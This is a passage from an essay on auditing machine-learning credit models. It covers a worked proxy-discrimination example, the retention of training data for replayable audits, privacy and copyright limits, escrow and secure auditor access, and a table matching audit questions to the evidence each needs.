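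|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 − 1.2 − 1.0 = −1.3 | 0.21 | Refuse |
| Neuron 2 | 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1 | 0.48 | Refuse |
| Neuron 3 | 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3 | 0.43 | Refuse |
| Neurons 2 and 3 | 0.9 | 0.71 | Approve |

The postcode lowers the score by two routes, and the applicant would still be refused if only one were removed. If the lender offered to delete input 3, the auditor would know this wasn't enough. But the weights don't show what inputs 3 and 4 stand for.

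The lender's data-preparation code defines the network's inputs. Input 3 is the percentage of past loans in the postcode that defaulted, a group average much like Earnest's college default rate. Input 4 is the distance in kilometres to the nearest branch.

The labels are also inconsistent, because the regional office that handled this postcode recorded a default after one missed payment, while other offices waited for three. Of 400 past loans in the postcode, 32 are labelled "default", which gives the 8%. Only 16, or 4% of the loans, would have counted as defaults elsewhere.

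Correcting input 3 from 8 to 4 brings neuron 2 to zero, but the applicant's score rises only to 0.48, so the lender would still refuse. The faulty labels may also have affected the weight on distance, because most of that office's borrowers lived far from a branch. The auditor could retrain the network with corrected labels, but without the original seed and order of examples, the result might differ for unrelated reasons. The auditor also can't be sure that the lender handed over the data it really used.

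A replayable record addresses both problems. The auditor checks the data against a fingerprint that the lender filed before launch, reruns the training and gets exactly the same weights. Then the auditor corrects the labels, recalculates input 3 and retrains with everything else unchanged. Suppose the weight on neuron 3 shrinks from −0.2 to −0.1 and the other weights barely change. The sum becomes 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and the score 0.60, so the lender would have approved the loan.

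Even then, nobody knows whether this applicant would have repaid. The lender can't fully establish from its data whether distance predicts default, because it has no repayment records for applicants it refused. The replay also doesn't show whether distance is a fair reason to refuse someone, or why anyone chose it.

In the United States, a lender's reasons for using a factor have become more important. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the final version of the rule change mentioned earlier, removes the effects test. A neutral-looking factor now breaks this rule only if it serves as a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it to favour or disadvantage people on that basis. The auditor's queries alone would therefore probably not prove a claim under this federal law. Internal messages about why the lender added the postcode might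 matter more than any measurement of the network. Other laws may still allow claims based on effects, as the Supreme Court has held that the Fair Housing Act does.

### Why the record has to be kept

The auditor could find the labelling error only because the lender had kept its labels and rules. If the lender had deleted them, the auditor would still have known that the postcode lowered the score, but could not have shown that half of the recorded defaults were doubtful. Collecting the data again might not help, because borrowers' records change and the staff who set the labelling rule may have left.

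Excluding data can leave even less of a trace. If a developer removed self-employed applicants before training, an auditor could find that the network scores them inaccurately without learning that the training data included none.

The same is true of what a developer chose to reward. Cen and Alur recount that around 2017, one of the formulas Facebook used to rank posts gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook detected the problem only in 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An outsider could have noticed that posts with angry reactions did well, but would have needed the company's records to learn the weight those reactions were given.

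NTIA's *AI System Documentation* (2024), a chapter of the policy report mentioned earlier, agrees that developers should keep documentation during a system's development and use, and for some years afterwards. Commenters suggested keeping it for three years or for at least seven. One commenter, Audit AI, proposed that developers keep at least what is needed to retrain the model, including the dataset, architecture, settings, starting weights and random seed.

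Audit AI's minimum is right for high-stakes decisions, but it should also cover labelling rules, exclusions and human approvals, even though retraining doesn't strictly require them. The most sensible end date for the period is when nobody can any longer challenge a decision the model made, because a fixed number of years from launch could run out while the lender is still using the model.

The settlement with Earnest shows that such duties are practical for a lender. At least once a year, Earnest must take an inventory of its models, covering the training algorithms, the training and test data, the parameters and the dates of use. It must keep documentation of each automated decision for four years and give the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office raw data about the state's consumers on request. But an inventory can be just a list, so Earnest may not have to keep the training data itself.

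### Storage, privacy and copyright

The Scottish Government's *European Commission white paper on artificial intelligence*, its response to the 2020 proposals, lists several objections to compulsory retention. One is that keeping the data may be disproportionate for deep networks, which need very large training sets. This objection is weak for most credit and hiring models, because their files would fit on an ordinary disk. The burden is real for large language models, but a regulator could reduce it by requiring all the data from later rounds of training on the task in question and only a limited number of checkpoints from the original run.

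The Scottish Government also notes that some systems keep learning, which means their training data keeps changing. The provider could save the system's starting state and log each new batch of data in order. If the provider can't identify which version made a decision, it probably shouldn't let the system retrain itself when the decisions are this serious.

Privacy is a harder problem because, as Tonkin and Tourte explain in *Challenges in Data Preservation for AI and ML Systems*, the GDPR lets people withdraw consent and ask an organisation to erase their data, so datasets normally change over time. The right to erasure does not apply to data that the law obliges an organisation to keep. A clear legal duty to retain training data would therefore exempt it from erasure, provided the duty was necessary and proportionate. The law should also forbid using the stored data for anything except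 audits, and set a date for deleting it.

Lenders will still have to delete some records. A lender could prepare for this by fingerprinting each loan record separately and then fingerprinting the list of fingerprints. It could later erase one person's record and still prove that the others were unchanged. The lender should add a random number to each record before fingerprinting it, and erase that number along with the record, so that nobody could recover the contents by guessing. Auditors could not do an exact replay after an erasure, so the lender should log the deletion to explain why.

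Keeping data can also protect the people it describes. Tonkin and Tourte list removing someone's data among the tasks that good preservation makes easier. A company that has thrown away its training set may be unable to tell a person whether their records were ever in it.

Copyright matters mainly for models trained on text, images and music from the internet. Tonkin and Tourte describe much of this material as having dubious licences or none, and a developer might say it can't lawfully keep copies. But it has already copied the material to train the model, and Casper and colleagues note that auditors may need the data to judge whether that copying was legal. Legislators could let developers keep a locked copy for audits only. A list of web addresses is a poor substitute because pages change and disappear.

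### Secrets, theft and where to keep the files

Companies have good reasons to guard this material. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial AI product. Casper and colleagues answer that inspection doesn't require handing over copies, and they describe three kinds of safeguard:

- **Remote access.** The auditor runs tests on the weights through an interface that doesn't allow copying. In one version, the auditor develops the tests on a mock model and mock data, and the company runs them on the real ones.
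- **Secure rooms.** The auditor works at the company's premises with full access. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors, does something similar at nuclear facilities.
- **Legal duties.** Financial auditors already sign confidentiality agreements and have to avoid conflicts of interest. Regulators can punish those who misuse what they learn.

Remote access needs careful design. Casper and colleagues warn that some results, such as weights multiplied by their inputs, could let someone reconstruct the model. They suggest a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests. For a credit scorer, a secure room is probably simpler, and the auditor can finish the work there in a few days.

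Escrow would keep the files available if the company deleted its own copies or went bankrupt, which the requirements above would not do. The company would deposit an encrypted copy with an independent body, which would release it only under conditions fixed in advance, such as an order from the regulator. However, a store of many companies' models and customer data would attract thieves. Keeping the copies offline and dividing the decryption key between the company and the escrow body would reduce this risk, though a court would then need some way to obtain the company's half. Escrow seems worth the trouble only for systems that could do grave harm or that affect a very large number of people.

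A regulator should require a company to keep its data even if the company also lodges a commitment, which is a fingerprint of the data. Lodging one costs almost nothing, and a well-made fingerprint reveals practically nothing about the files. But nobody can reconstruct a dataset from its fingerprint, so if the company later deletes the data, the regulator can't use the fingerprint to investigate anything.

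### Small firms, bought-in models and paperwork

The main burden on a small lender is likely to be staff time, since someone has to write down the labelling rules and save the right files. The best way to reduce this work is with standard forms and software, of the kind described earlier, that saves the files automatically. A blanket exemption for small lenders would be a mistake, because a refusal does the same harm to an applicant whatever the lender's size.

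Many small firms don't train their own models. Tonkin and Tourte point out that users of a pretrained model may have had no say in its training data and no access to it. Such a firm can still keep its own fine-tuning data, its instructions to the model and a record of the exact version it used. The supplier should have to keep the rest and show it directly to the regulator. That way, the supplier would also not have to reveal secrets to its customers.

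If a supplier refuses, or changes the model without notice, the firm can't meet these duties and should use another model for high-stakes decisions. This would exclude some good models at first, but it would also give suppliers a commercial reason to keep records.

The last objection is that companies will produce documents without changing what they do. Earnest's written policy required its compliance officer to receive a certification that each new lending criterion met the company's fair-lending rules. According to the Attorney General, the officer never received one. The policy would have looked reassuring to anyone who read it without asking for the certifications.

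Regulators can guard against this by testing the record against the model. An auditor can replay a few training steps, recalculate some inputs from the original applications and check whether the reasons in refusal notices are true. In the Earnest case, the Attorney General alleged that employees had to pick reasons from a menu that left out some factors the models used, so they chose other reasons. Comparing a few dozen notices with the model would probably have exposed this. Regulators also have to be willing to stop a company from using a bad model, however well documented it is.

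### Matching the evidence to the question

A regulator doesn't need every kind of evidence for every audit. The table below lists the minimum evidence that would normally answer each question. These minimums are a judgement based on the cases and experiments above, and no law sets them out in this form.

| Audit question | Least evidence that answers it |
|---|---|
| Would a different postcode have changed this decision? | The logged application and queries to the version that made the decision |
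| Do two groups get different results on average? | Many queries or past decisions, with each person's group |
| Did the lender give the auditor the model it really uses? | The weights, a fingerprint lodged at launch and logged decisions to reproduce |
| How does the postcode lower the score, and would deleting one input stop it? | The weights, the preparation code and a varied set of applications |
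| What do the labels record, and whom did the developer leave out? | The data before and after filtering, the labels and the rules for both |
| Could the lender have built a fairer model that predicts as well? | The data, code and settings |
| Did these data produce these weights? | A replayable record and a fingerprint lodged before the dispute |
| Would the same training run with correct labels have approved the applicant? | A replayable record and the means to correct the labels |
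| Did anyone intend to exclude a group? | Internal messages, records of approvals and interviews |
| Is the rule an acceptable reason for refusal? | The answers to the relevant questions above, and a judgement under law and policy |

The duties should depend on how much a wrong decision could harm someone. An early example of this approach is the Future of Privacy Forum's *Beyond Explainability* (2018), which recommended that the depth of a review vary with a model's intended use, its effect on individual rights and the quality of its training data. The levels proposed below follow the same principle, and each includes the duties of the one before.

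| Stakes | Examples | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Minor and easy to put right | Sorting customers' emails | Allow queries on request; record the model's version and supplier |
| Serious for the person affected | Credit, hiring | Log every decision; keep the complete training record until nobody can challenge the model's last decision; lodge fingerprints before launch; open the weights, data and code to inspection; justify any opaque model where a readable one is feasible |
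| Possibly irreversible, or affecting millions | Diagnosis and treatment, a credit score that most lenders use | Place a copy of the record in escrow; have an outside auditor replay part of the training and test the model on local cases before launch |
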